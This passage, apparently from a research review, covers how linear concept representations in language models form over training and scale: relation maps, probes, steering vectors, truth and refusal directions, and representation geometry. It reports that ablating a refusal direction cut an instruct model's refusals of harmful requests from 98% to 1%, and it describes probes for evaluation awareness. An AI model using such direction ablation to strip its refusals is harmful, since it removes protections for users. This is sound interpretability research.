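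Two scores measure the quality of the map. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same next token as the model. This can mislead early in training, when a model may give the same answer to almost every prompt, because a map that ignores its input would then match it perfectly. Causality tests the map by intervention. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. If o′ is the final activation for a guitarist, the map implies a change to the subject's activation of

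Δs = W⁺(o′ − o),

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The researchers add Δs to s, run the rest of the model and check whether its answer changes as intended. Causality is the share of such edits that succeed. Merullo and colleagues mostly rely on this score, so their main results concern what the model uses.

### How often the model has seen the facts

Merullo and colleagues studied 24 relations, such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive, in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two sizes of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data and checkpoints. They tested OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B after 41, 104, 209, 419, 628 and 838 billion tokens, and after 1 and 2 trillion. They fitted each map on the same eight examples at every checkpoint, including examples the model got wrong. In a separate check, maps fitted on wrong answers worked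 about as well as maps fitted on right ones.

To count how often subjects and objects co-occur, they rebuilt OLMo's training batches in their original order and searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names. A subject and object co-occur if both appear in the same training sequence. Counting by document would slightly overcount, because training splits long documents and the two names may end up in different sequences. Co-occurrence doesn't guarantee that the text states the fact, but earlier work found it to be a good proxy.

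How often a subject and object co-occur correlates with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Seeing France and Paris together therefore seems to matter more than seeing either one often. Merullo and colleagues treat causality above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity. Relations reach this level on average once their subject–object pairs have co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Some relations below these thresholds also have good linear maps.

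Exposure and training time increase together, so following one relation can't separate their effects. Comparing relations at the same checkpoint can, because their counts differ widely. Relations already above the threshold at 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, are very likely to have high causality by then, while rarer ones are not. If linearity depended on the stage of training, common and rare relations would become linear at about the same time. If facts are spread evenly through the text, one that appears 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens will appear about 49,000 times by the end. One that reaches 1,000 only at the end will have appeared about 20 times by the first checkpoint.

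This is a correlation, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim. Testing one would require training a second model on text with some of the mentions removed. Frequently mentioned relations may also be simpler in other ways. The most common ones tend to concern countries, which appear in many contexts, so a model may represent them well for reasons unrelated to any one fact. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42, though co-occurrence is a poorer proxy there because a text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history".

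The link is strong enough that linearity can be used to estimate frequency in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo to predict how often an object appears in the training text, then applied it to GPT-J, which has different training data. With the LRE scores as inputs, 65% of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when the inputs were only the model's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer. Linearity therefore provides information about frequency beyond what accuracy and confidence provide. The estimates are noisy, however. The regression predicted 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

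### Stars and constellations

High causality usually goes with high accuracy. In the final OLMo-7B, causality and accuracy on prompts with five solved examples differ by 11 percentage points on average. This does not necessarily mean that a model represents a relation linearly once it knows the facts.

The relation between stars and their constellations is the clearest counterexample. OLMo-7B names the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality is only 44%. The star and constellation co-occur an average of about 21 times in the training text, far below the threshold. The model evidently has the information, but a single affine map doesn't describe how it gets from the star to its constellation. A probe study that measured only accuracy would miss this distinction. Relations between products and companies show a similar gap and are also rare.

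Low causality has several possible explanations. The model may store each star separately, with no common rule linking stars to their constellations. It may use different affine maps for different groups of stars, so that the average map works for none of them. Or the relevant computation may happen at a layer or token other than the one the researchers edited. The count may also be too low, because astronomers often write a constellation's name in the Latin genitive, as in "Alpha Boötis" for the brightest star in Boötes, and a search for the usual name would miss these mentions.

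Knowledge and linearity usually develop together, but either can come first. For the relation between foods and their countries, linearity came first at some checkpoints, where causality was 65% and accuracy was only 42%. Edits along a common linear map could already change the model's answers before it reliably gave the right ones. Further training closed the gap.

### Does a larger model need fewer examples?

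The thresholds fall as the models get larger, from about 4,000 co-occurrences at 1 billion parameters to 2,000 at 6 billion and 1,000 at 7 billion. If model size caused this drop, a larger model trained on the same text would represent more relations linearly, because rarer facts would pass its lower threshold.

Three models are too few to establish a link between model size and the threshold. GPT-J and OLMo-7B are almost the same size, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of two, so something other than size can have an effect that large. They differ in architecture and training data, and the researchers had to count GPT-J's co-occurrences by document, which inflates the numbers slightly. The remaining comparison is between two sizes of OLMo, where a difference could come from any detail of how each was trained. When presenting the thresholds, Merullo and colleagues say that three models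 are too few for conclusions, which is a better guide than their summary of findings, where they list model size among the factors related to linear representations. A stronger test would fit the same maps to every size of Pythia, because those models share the same training text.

### Concepts that become readable early

Most studies of other concepts train a new probe at every checkpoint. This shows when a concept becomes linearly decodable, but not whether its direction stays the same between checkpoints or whether the model uses that direction.

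Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, trained probes on all 360 checkpoints of Amber, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used five datasets, covering truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness, and trained a separate probe at each of 32 layers in every checkpoint, which made 11,520 probes per dataset. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. It rose early in training and then fluctuated until the end. The same early rise appeared in OLMo-7B.

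The probes detect more concrete things than their labels suggest. The robustness probe, for example, detects whether someone has randomly changed the case of some letters, which a model could represent well before it understood much of the text. Its early success is therefore only weak evidence that the model has a concept of trustworthiness. The plateau is also hard to interpret because the researchers didn't compare linear and nonlinear probes.

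Qian and colleagues also estimated how strongly the activations and labels depend on each other, using a statistic that can detect both linear and nonlinear dependence. The estimate kept rising while linear accuracy fluctuated, which is what we would expect if later training added information that linear probes miss but a nonlinear probe might detect. But the statistic also depends on the distances between activations, which can change during training even if the arrangement of the concept doesn't.

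*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probed 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B for 12 properties, including parts of speech, types of name and how common a word is. It scored each probe by its selectivity, meaning how much better it did than a probe trained on random labels. Decodability usually rose during training and then levelled off.

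The model's behaviour was also tracked for one property, whether an upcoming verb would be singular or plural. A probe on Pythia-410M predicted this from the words before the verb. The probe improved fastest at about step 300 of training (0.6 billion tokens), while the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at about step 1,400 (3 billion tokens). The number of the verb was therefore becoming decodable well before the model reliably preferred the grammatical sentence.

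The delay may be shorter than it appears from these dates. A classifier given only the last word before the verb was 84.7% accurate, and the probe didn't clearly exceed that until about step 1,000, when it reached 93%. Some of the probe's early improvement could therefore come from the last word alone, and selectivity doesn't correct for this. The probe and the behavioural test also used different sentences.

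Early in training, a language model predicts common words regardless of context. In the same study, Pythia-1B's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128, then moved away as the model learned to use context. But a linear probe could still recover a word's frequency from the activations long afterwards.

Wang and colleagues also measured whether training was still acting on the directions their probes found. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation points in the direction that would most increase the model's prediction error. If a probe uses k directions in a space of d dimensions, random directions would capture a share k/d of the squared gradient on average. The measure is

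log₂(actual share ÷ (k/d)),

minus the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. A value of 1 means that the concept's directions are twice as over-represented in the gradient as those of the control.

The first clear peak in loss sensitivity came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. This order depends on the definition, because the point at which half of the total sensitivity had accumulated came before the steepest rise for only 4 of 12 properties in each model. A more informative result for linearity is that about 45% of the curves for individual layers had several peaks, some of them after decodability had levelled off. A flat probe score therefore doesn't mean that training has stopped affecting a concept's directions. However, the researchers warn that sensitivity of the loss is not the same as causal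 use.

### Which features the model uses

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features that affect the model's answers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads activations from several checkpoints at once. It turns them into one list of features, most of them zero for any given token, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that shared list:

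f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c x_c + b_enc) and x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_c,

where x_c is the activation at checkpoint c and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a separate direction for every checkpoint, given by a column of W_dec,c. A feature can therefore persist while its direction changes completely.

To measure causal importance, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set a feature to zero. They calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. In Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The share for a feature representing the word fragment "-ans" fell from 53% to 33% to 15%, while a feature for prepositions had almost all of its effect at the last checkpoint. Of the three pairs of checkpoints, those at 4 and 286 billion tokens had the largest number of important features in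 common. New important features still appeared after accuracy on the task had levelled off, and these tended to represent broader grammatical categories.

This fits the idea that linear features become more abstract with training, as Marks and Tegmark proposed for model size. The result doesn't show that representations become more linear. A crosscoder always describes activations as sums of directions, so it either spreads nonlinear structure over several features or leaves it in the reconstruction error. Bayazit and colleagues also interpreted the features by hand from example texts, and estimated most causal effects from gradients rather than by removing each feature.

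In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) compared what can be decoded from a model's activations with what the rest of the model needs. At eight checkpoints of each of seven models, they split activations into components and looked for a small set that would preserve a chosen target. They kept 83% of the components to preserve the output of a linear readout, but only 7% to preserve the model's own predictions, with accuracy falling by 0.8 percentage points. The smaller set captured only about 4% of the original variance, so the model mostly did not need the directions with the most variance. The exact shares depend on how heavily the method penalises extra components, and the researchers tested only one setting.

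Rebuilding the final checkpoint's activations from those of earlier checkpoints lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The reconstruction used a trained affine map between the earlier and final components. Because that map could rotate every direction, the result suggests that early checkpoints contain much of the needed information, but not that the directions stay fixed.

A model's causal use of a representation can also change with its size. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers of different sizes and tested whether they represent semantic roles (who did what to whom). They compared the models by size, not across training checkpoints. In the "frozen" condition, they trained only a linear readout and the token embeddings, not the transformer layers. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between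 predicted and correct answers. The last column shows the change on questions about the agent (the one who acts) after they disabled neurons that seemed to represent agents.

| Transformer parameters | Untrained layers | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Agent neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | −2.9 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | −1.9 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | +1.9 |
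| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | +14.4 |

The frozen score rises with model size, but the gap between it and the fully fine-tuned score grows from 8 points to 21. Fine-tuning changes the representation as well as the readout, so this gap does not compare linear and nonlinear readouts of the same representation. It may grow only because larger models learn the new task better.

Disabling agent neurons hurt the two smaller models and helped the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi infer that larger models spread semantic roles over more neurons. However, they disabled the neurons before fine-tuning, so the test measures how useful the neurons are for learning the task rather than how the original model uses them. The figures for these four models come from single runs, though the effect also weakened with size over five runs in GPT-2 and Pythia models. As with Kumar's deception signal,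 a wider spread wouldn't be evidence of lower linearity.

### Do directions survive further training?

Qian and colleagues tested persistence by steering. They took difference-in-means vectors from a checkpoint halfway through Amber's training and added them to AmberChat, the finished model after instruction tuning (training on example conversations). For comparison, they also made vectors from AmberChat itself. In the table, "truthful × informative" is the share of answers an automatic judge rated truthful multiplied by the share it rated informative, so a model scores lower for avoiding the question. The stereotype column gives accuracy at recognising stereotypes, using vectors made from a separate dataset.

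| Model | Source of vector | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmberChat | None | .393 | .373 | .538 |
| AmberChat | Halfway checkpoint | .732 | .684 | .580 |
| AmberChat | AmberChat | .698 | .662 | .583 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | None | .467 | .458 | .547 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | Earlier checkpoint | .671 | .646 | .579 |

Steering vectors from a checkpoint halfway through training worked about as well in AmberChat as its own vectors. The second half of training and the instruction tuning therefore can't have completely rearranged these directions, or the earlier vectors would point in essentially arbitrary directions in AmberChat. Checkpoints with higher probe accuracy also tended to give better steering vectors.

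The results are weaker evidence that the directions stayed exactly the same. A vector can work even if only part of it lies along the current direction, particularly when the researchers choose the layer and strength that give the best results, as they did here. The older vectors could also have larger side effects. The stereotype vector from the halfway checkpoint lowered AmberChat's "truthful × informative" score from .373 to .285, while AmberChat's own vector lowered it to .335. Measuring the angle between the old and new vectors, and steering with random vectors of the same length, would show how much of each direction survived.

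*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will succeed at a task. A probe trained on the checkpoint from step 400,000 of Apertus-8B still had an AUROC of 0.74 on the checkpoint from step 2,627,000. Such a probe needn't rely on a single concept direction, but its success suggests that the activations keep a broadly similar format over more than two million training steps.

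### Truth and refusal after instruction tuning

Whether a direction survives instruction tuning seems to depend on what the model learns during tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on example conversations (SFT) and with Meta's final instruction-tuned model (Instruct). They took a difference-in-means truth direction from each model and tested it on statements about a new topic. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent with its own direction and with the base model's direction.

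| Test statements | SFT, own direction | SFT, base direction | Instruct, own direction | Instruct, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Mixed facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

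The base model's truth direction is at most 2.3 points worse than the tuned model's own, and it is often better. It also steers the Instruct model's answers on city statements, with an effect of 0.90 compared with 0.88 for that model's own direction. So the model uses much the same truth direction before and after tuning, at least when the prompt asks for a true-or-false judgment.

Refusal behaves differently. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, and removing the SFT model's direction cut it to 36%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding the base direction made the Instruct model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, whereas adding its own direction made it refuse all of them. The base direction still worked on the SFT model, however, where adding it caused refusals of 85% of harmless requests.

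The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Its direction may therefore mostly separate harmful topics from harmless ones, while tuning creates the link between harmful topics and refusal. Tuning does not need to create a similar link for truth, because predicting ordinary text already rewards a model for distinguishing true statements from false ones. This explanation fits the results, but Du and colleagues did not test it, and their truth experiments cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

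*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In the Olmo models, the cosine between the base direction and the directions after tuning was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. The directions at the three later stages of training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so tuning mostly preserved the base direction at both sizes and changed it less in the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and estimation error can also lower the cosine between two probes.

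A direction can survive even when the model starts to use it differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their tuned versions. In every model, probes could tell almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true, yet several base models answered questions about these statements poorly. Tuning largely fixed the answers. By the middle layers of the four models Laubrock traced, the improvement came from activations at the words after the statement, where the model turns what it has read into an answer.

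Tuning can also make the answers worse. When the same models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text, their answers were less sensitive to the difference on average after tuning, although probes separated the two kinds of text well. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to the tuning data, which changed the answers substantially but barely changed the probes' results on the text itself.

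## Overall geometry across size and training

Every measure so far starts from a concept a researcher has chosen. Other studies describe how many dimensions the whole cloud of activations fills, how evenly it fills them, and how it changes from layer to layer. These measures need no labels, so researchers can apply them the same way to every model and checkpoint. They also avoid the risk of choosing the wrong description of a concept, as happened with the black and white Othello pieces. However, the cloud's shape can change a great deal without making any particular concept more or less linear.

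### How linear is the step between layers?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map can predict the activations at one layer from those at the layer before. Let the rows of X and Y be the activations for the same tokens at two successive layers. After centring both matrices and scaling each to an overall length of 1, the score is

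score = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²,

where A can be any square matrix. This is the R² of the best linear prediction, so a score of 1 means that the step is exactly linear. Every transformer they tested scored close to 1, including models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families.

Much of this comes from the residual stream. A layer adds its output B to what it receives, so before scaling, Y = X + B. A linear map can copy X perfectly, which leaves only the errors in predicting B. If s is the score for predicting B alone, then

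score = 1 − (1 − s) × ‖B‖² / ‖Y‖².

If a layer's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream, the linearity score is at least 0.99 even when a linear map cannot predict any of that output. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layer outputs are short compared with the residual stream, and that the score drops considerably for the outputs alone.

Even a perfectly linear step wouldn't show that concepts are directions. For example, in the number comparisons that Marks and Tegmark used, let x be 1 if the first number is greater and −1 if it is smaller, and let y be 1 if the statement contains "larger" and −1 if it contains "smaller". The statement is true when x and y match. If a model stores only the pair (x, y), truth is not a direction, because no straight line separates the two true cases from the two false ones. Yet a layer that copies this pair unchanged has a score of 1. No other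 linear step A would help, because applying a probe w to Ah gives the same result as applying the probe Aᵀw to the original representation h.

Now suppose that the layer also writes 0.1xy into an empty third coordinate. This coordinate is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, so truth becomes a direction. A linear map can predict the first two coordinates perfectly and the third not at all. If the four cases are equally common, the three coordinates have variances of 1, 1 and 0.01. The score barely changes, to 2/2.01, or 0.995, even though the layer has done all the nonlinear computation needed to make truth linearly readable.

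Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the score gradually fell during pretraining in all the open models whose checkpoints they examined, and rose during fine-tuning in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. But they included the residual stream only in the pretraining scores, so the two trends are not directly comparable. By the formula above, the pretraining score could fall just because layer outputs grew longer relative to the stream.

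The increase during fine-tuning was not consistently related to model size. On yes-or-no reading questions, it was 0.22 for the 125-million-parameter OPT model, 0.38 at 1.3 billion and 0.36 at 2.7 billion. For three sizes of GPT-2, the increases on the same task were 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04.

In one experiment, a model's layers became less linear while a concept became more linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues pretrained a 650-million-parameter model with a penalty that pulled activations at successive layers towards the same direction. Compared with a model trained without the penalty, its layer outputs were harder to predict linearly, but linear probes were better at identifying the right ending to a story. The researchers suggest that the model compensated for the similarity between layers with more nonlinear processing. The experiment covers only one pair of models and one probing task, but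 this is the kind of result we would expect from the three-coordinate example.

### Linear and intrinsic dimension

A shape's intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on it, and its linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. The linear dimension can be larger if the shape is curved. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a linear dimension of 2, because it takes a plane to contain it. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) compares these two quantities in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

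They took the linear dimension to be the number of principal components that together account for 99% of the variance. To estimate the intrinsic dimension, they used the distances from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the points fill I dimensions evenly at this small scale, the number within a distance r grows in proportion to r^I. It follows that

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−I).

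The median ratio is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimated dimension is the value of I that best fits the ratios in the data.

The researchers generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots, each filled with one of 50 words for things such as jobs, colours and animals. They also tested shuffled versions of these sentences and ordinary text from the Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset. The table shows how much each kind of dimension grows, averaged across layers, for each dimension added to a model's width.

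| Text | Increase in linear dimension | Increase in intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.46 | 0.0023 |
| Template sentences, shuffled | 0.62 | 0.0011 |
| The Pile | 0.81 | 0.0017 |

Increasing the width from 512 to 4,096 would therefore add about 2,900 linear dimensions on the Pile but only about 6 intrinsic ones. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues describe the intrinsic dimension as stable across model sizes. An increase of 6 is small for an eightfold increase in width, though not negligible for a quantity on the order of 10.

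Larger models' activations spread a similar number of intrinsic dimensions over far more linear ones. This doesn't show that larger models are more curved, because the same gap can arise when every concept is a direction. Suppose a model gave each of the 600 words in the template its own direction and represented a sentence as the sum of 12 of these vectors, one for each slot. Every word would be represented linearly, but the activations would fill 588 linear dimensions (49 for each slot), even though just 12 choices determine a sentence. A wider model might fill more dimensions because it stores more features, each along a straight line.

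A higher linear dimension does not mean that a representation is more linear. Shuffling the words raised the linear dimension and lowered the intrinsic one. In most of the models, the linear dimension also closely tracked how poorly a file-compression program compressed the sentences. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues infer that the linear dimension reflects the superficial variety of the text, while the intrinsic dimension reflects how its meaning is composed.

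The linear dimension is also sensitive to a few coordinates with extreme values. In some layers of Pythia-160M, such coordinates caused fewer than 50 components to account for 99% of the variance on shuffled text. Raising the cutoff to 99.9% reduced the problem. Such an outlier could look like a trend in a comparison across model sizes.

In all three Pythia sizes tracked through training (410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), the intrinsic dimension fell sharply until about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. The layers then diverged, and scores on language benchmarks began to rise. The linear dimension changed at about the same time, as did both dimensions on shuffled text. The Pythia models all train on the same number of tokens per step, so the timing seems to depend on the amount of training rather than on model size. A probe for the number of an upcoming verb also began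 to clearly beat its baseline in Pythia-410M at about this point, but the coincidence doesn't show that the change in geometry made the verb's number or anything else more linear.

How widely activations spread does vary with model size. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* reports that activations often collapse into a narrow cone as they pass through a model's layers, and that within a model family the collapse is much stronger in smaller models than in larger ones. Untrained models already show it, so training can't be the only cause. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a wider spread also goes with better predictions of text.

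A narrow cone needn't make concepts harder to read. Adding the same long vector c to every activation makes them all point in nearly the same direction. But since

w · (h + c) + b = w · h + (b + w · c),

a probe can recover its old accuracy just by changing its offset.

### Expansion and compression during training

Counting dimensions with a cutoff ignores how unevenly the activations fill them. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used a measure called RankMe, or effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component, then

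RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A hundred directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 100. If one direction has 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective rank is 2.2. The researchers also fitted a power law in which the variance of the i-th component is proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

They applied both measures to the last layer of OLMo-2 and Pythia models throughout pretraining. The models' prediction error fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases. The activations first collapsed onto a few directions while the learning rate was still ramping up. They then spread across more directions, increasing their effective rank two- to threefold, and later became concentrated again. The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers and in Pythia models from 160 million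 to 12 billion parameters, so the sequence doesn't distinguish small models from large ones in this range. OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in its training.

The phases roughly coincided with changes in behaviour. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions agreed increasingly with the frequencies of word sequences in its training text. That agreement levelled off around the start of the compression, and accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly afterwards. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe these links as correlational.

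The same sequence appeared in a simple model with a linear feature extractor and a linear classifier. The model learned to separate common classes early and rare ones later, and directions that already had a lot of variance grew fastest. With fewer feature dimensions than classes, it reused its dominant directions for the rare classes, which lowered the effective rank. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions. Language models meet both conditions for compression, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which is roughly 98 per dimension in the 70-million-parameter model and 12 per dimension in the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

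We can't infer from expansion or compression alone whether concepts have become more linear. Stretching the cloud along some axes and shrinking it along others can greatly change the effective rank without changing what a linear probe can read, because the probe only has to rescale its weights. A fixed penalty on large weights can interfere with this rescaling, as it did with the untrained vision model.

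The directions with the most variance may also matter little to the task. Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the top 10 principal components from the activations, or kept only the top 10 or 50. They then measured accuracy on four-choice science questions, where guessing gives about .25.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | .838 | .849 | .225 | .318 |
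| Pythia-1.4B | .866 | .855 | .232 | .324 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .884 | .880 | .219 | .317 |
| Pythia-6.9B | .896 | .893 | .202 | .327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | .953 | .943 | .199 | .326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | .970 | .966 | .155 | .308 |

Removing the top 10 directions barely changed accuracy at any model size, while keeping only those 10 reduced it to chance or below. Li, Agrawal and colleagues take this as a reason to use measures that cover every direction, such as effective rank. But effective rank weights directions by their variance. In the example with one dominant direction, removing that direction raises the effective rank from 2.2 to 99. A large change in effective rank could therefore come from a few directions that barely affect accuracy.

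### Geometry after pretraining

Post-training can raise or lower effective rank. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured effective rank in Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with public checkpoints from each post-training stage. It rose during fine-tuning on example conversations and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. After 2,400 steps of this last stage, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. The researchers suggest that the fall in effective rank goes with a narrower range of solutions.

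The overall geometry can change without disrupting the directions that represent individual concepts. The truth direction from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for Tülu, worked about as well in the version fine-tuned on conversations as that version's own truth direction, even though this kind of training expands the activations as a whole.

Changes to the weights may explain this. Ruscio, Khedouri and Thompson (2026) compared how pretraining and preference training change a transformer's weights. Preference training mostly altered the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a layer attends to, and it altered them along the main directions of the activations they read. The changes to the matrices that write to the residual stream were hardly concentrated along the directions that the model's output depends on. This fits the evidence that tuning can change how a model uses a direction more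 than the direction itself, but they studied weights rather than concepts.

### Alignment with the output matrix

Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested something the measures above do not: whether distances between activations reflect the directions that the unembedding, W_U, uses to score the next token. The metric, Subspace PGA, compares a layer's pattern of distances with the pattern within the unembedding's "readout subspace" and with the patterns within random subspaces of the same size. The result is a z-score, so a z of 9 means that the alignment with the readout subspace is 9 standard deviations above the average for random ones.

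Xu tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. Intermediate layers were clearly aligned with the readout, with peak z-scores between 9 and 24. But the Pythia models with widths of 1,024 or less lost this alignment in their late layers as training continued, even though their predictions kept improving. Those with widths of 2,048 or more kept it throughout.

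The boundary falls between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Depth is unlikely to explain it, because Pythia-410M has 24 layers, more than Pythia-1B (16) and as many as Pythia-1.4B. Width and parameter count both increase across the boundary, so either could be the cause. Training models with the same number of parameters but different widths would separate the two effects.

Xu attributes the loss to limited capacity. In the small models, a few dominant directions move away from the readout during training. They mask the structure useful for prediction without destroying it, and removing them restores the alignment. Such masking is easy to produce because a direction with 90% of the variance also accounts for 90% of the average squared distance between activations, so the overall pattern of distances reveals little about the remaining directions. A linear probe, however, can ignore the dominant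 direction by giving it a weight of zero. The restored alignment supports masking, but it doesn't show that a shortage of dimensions caused the directions to move.

The unembedding also changes during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows its reorganisation through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. Alignment could therefore fall because of changes in the activations, the unembedding, or both. Comparing each checkpoint's activations with a single fixed unembedding would help separate these causes. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) shows that the effective rank of the unembedding depends on training choices such as batch size, while that of the final activations hardly does. Comparisons between model families are therefore harder to interpret than those within Pythia.

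Xu has since replaced the preprint with one on a different question, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). Its main text doesn't repeat the claim about model size, and its findings suggest a weakness in measures based on distance. Suppose a change to the final activation shifts the score of each token t by δₜ. Up to a constant factor, the squared distance that the scores move is the sum of (δₜ − δᵤ)² over all pairs of tokens, so every pair counts equally. The effect on the prediction is approximately

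½ Σ pₜpᵤ(δₜ − δᵤ)²,

where pₜ is the probability of token t. Only pairs of plausible tokens count for much here. After "She poured the milk into the", a small shift between "cup" and "glass" can reverse the prediction, while an equal shift between two absurd words changes almost nothing.

Xu tested this on ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, including the same seven sizes of Pythia. For each model, Xu took the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced an activation's component along them with its average. This changed the most probable next token in 25–48% of texts, compared with 10–29% for random changes of the same length. The pattern of distances can therefore miss differences that determine the next word. This might help explain how the small models' predictions kept improving while their measured alignment fell, though Xu didn't test that.

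Alignment with the output is a different property from the linearity of concepts. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), difference-in-means concept directions from five model families tended to avoid the dominant directions of the spectrum. A late layer could lose its alignment while probes for truth or grammatical number worked as well as before. Training such probes on the late layers of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B at each checkpoint would show whether the loss of alignment in the smaller model affects its concepts.

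## Small models trained to show when linear encoding forms

Researchers who train small models from scratch on artificial data know which variables produced each example. They can change the data or the width separately, repeat a run from several random starting points, and sometimes read the mechanism directly from the weights. Outsiders studying a released language model have no list of the concepts it needed to learn, and they can't change one feature of its training and run it again. But a small model may solve its task in a way that a large model trained on ordinary text never would.

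### A hidden variable worth inferring

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model trained only to predict text learns to represent truth because true statements tend to cluster together, as do false ones. A model that detects an error early in a passage can then assign higher probability to more errors later.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. Of the events with a definite label, 2.1% had not happened. Two events from the same article were both non-events 0.090% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels show whether events happened, not whether the writer was honest or accurate. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not happen would add to the count of non-events.

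Each example in the artificial training data is a sequence x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A hidden variable T equals 1 with probability ρ, which makes both attributes correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". When T equals 0, both attributes are random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". The model is not given T, but once it has learned the facts, it can infer T from whether y is the correct attribute for x.

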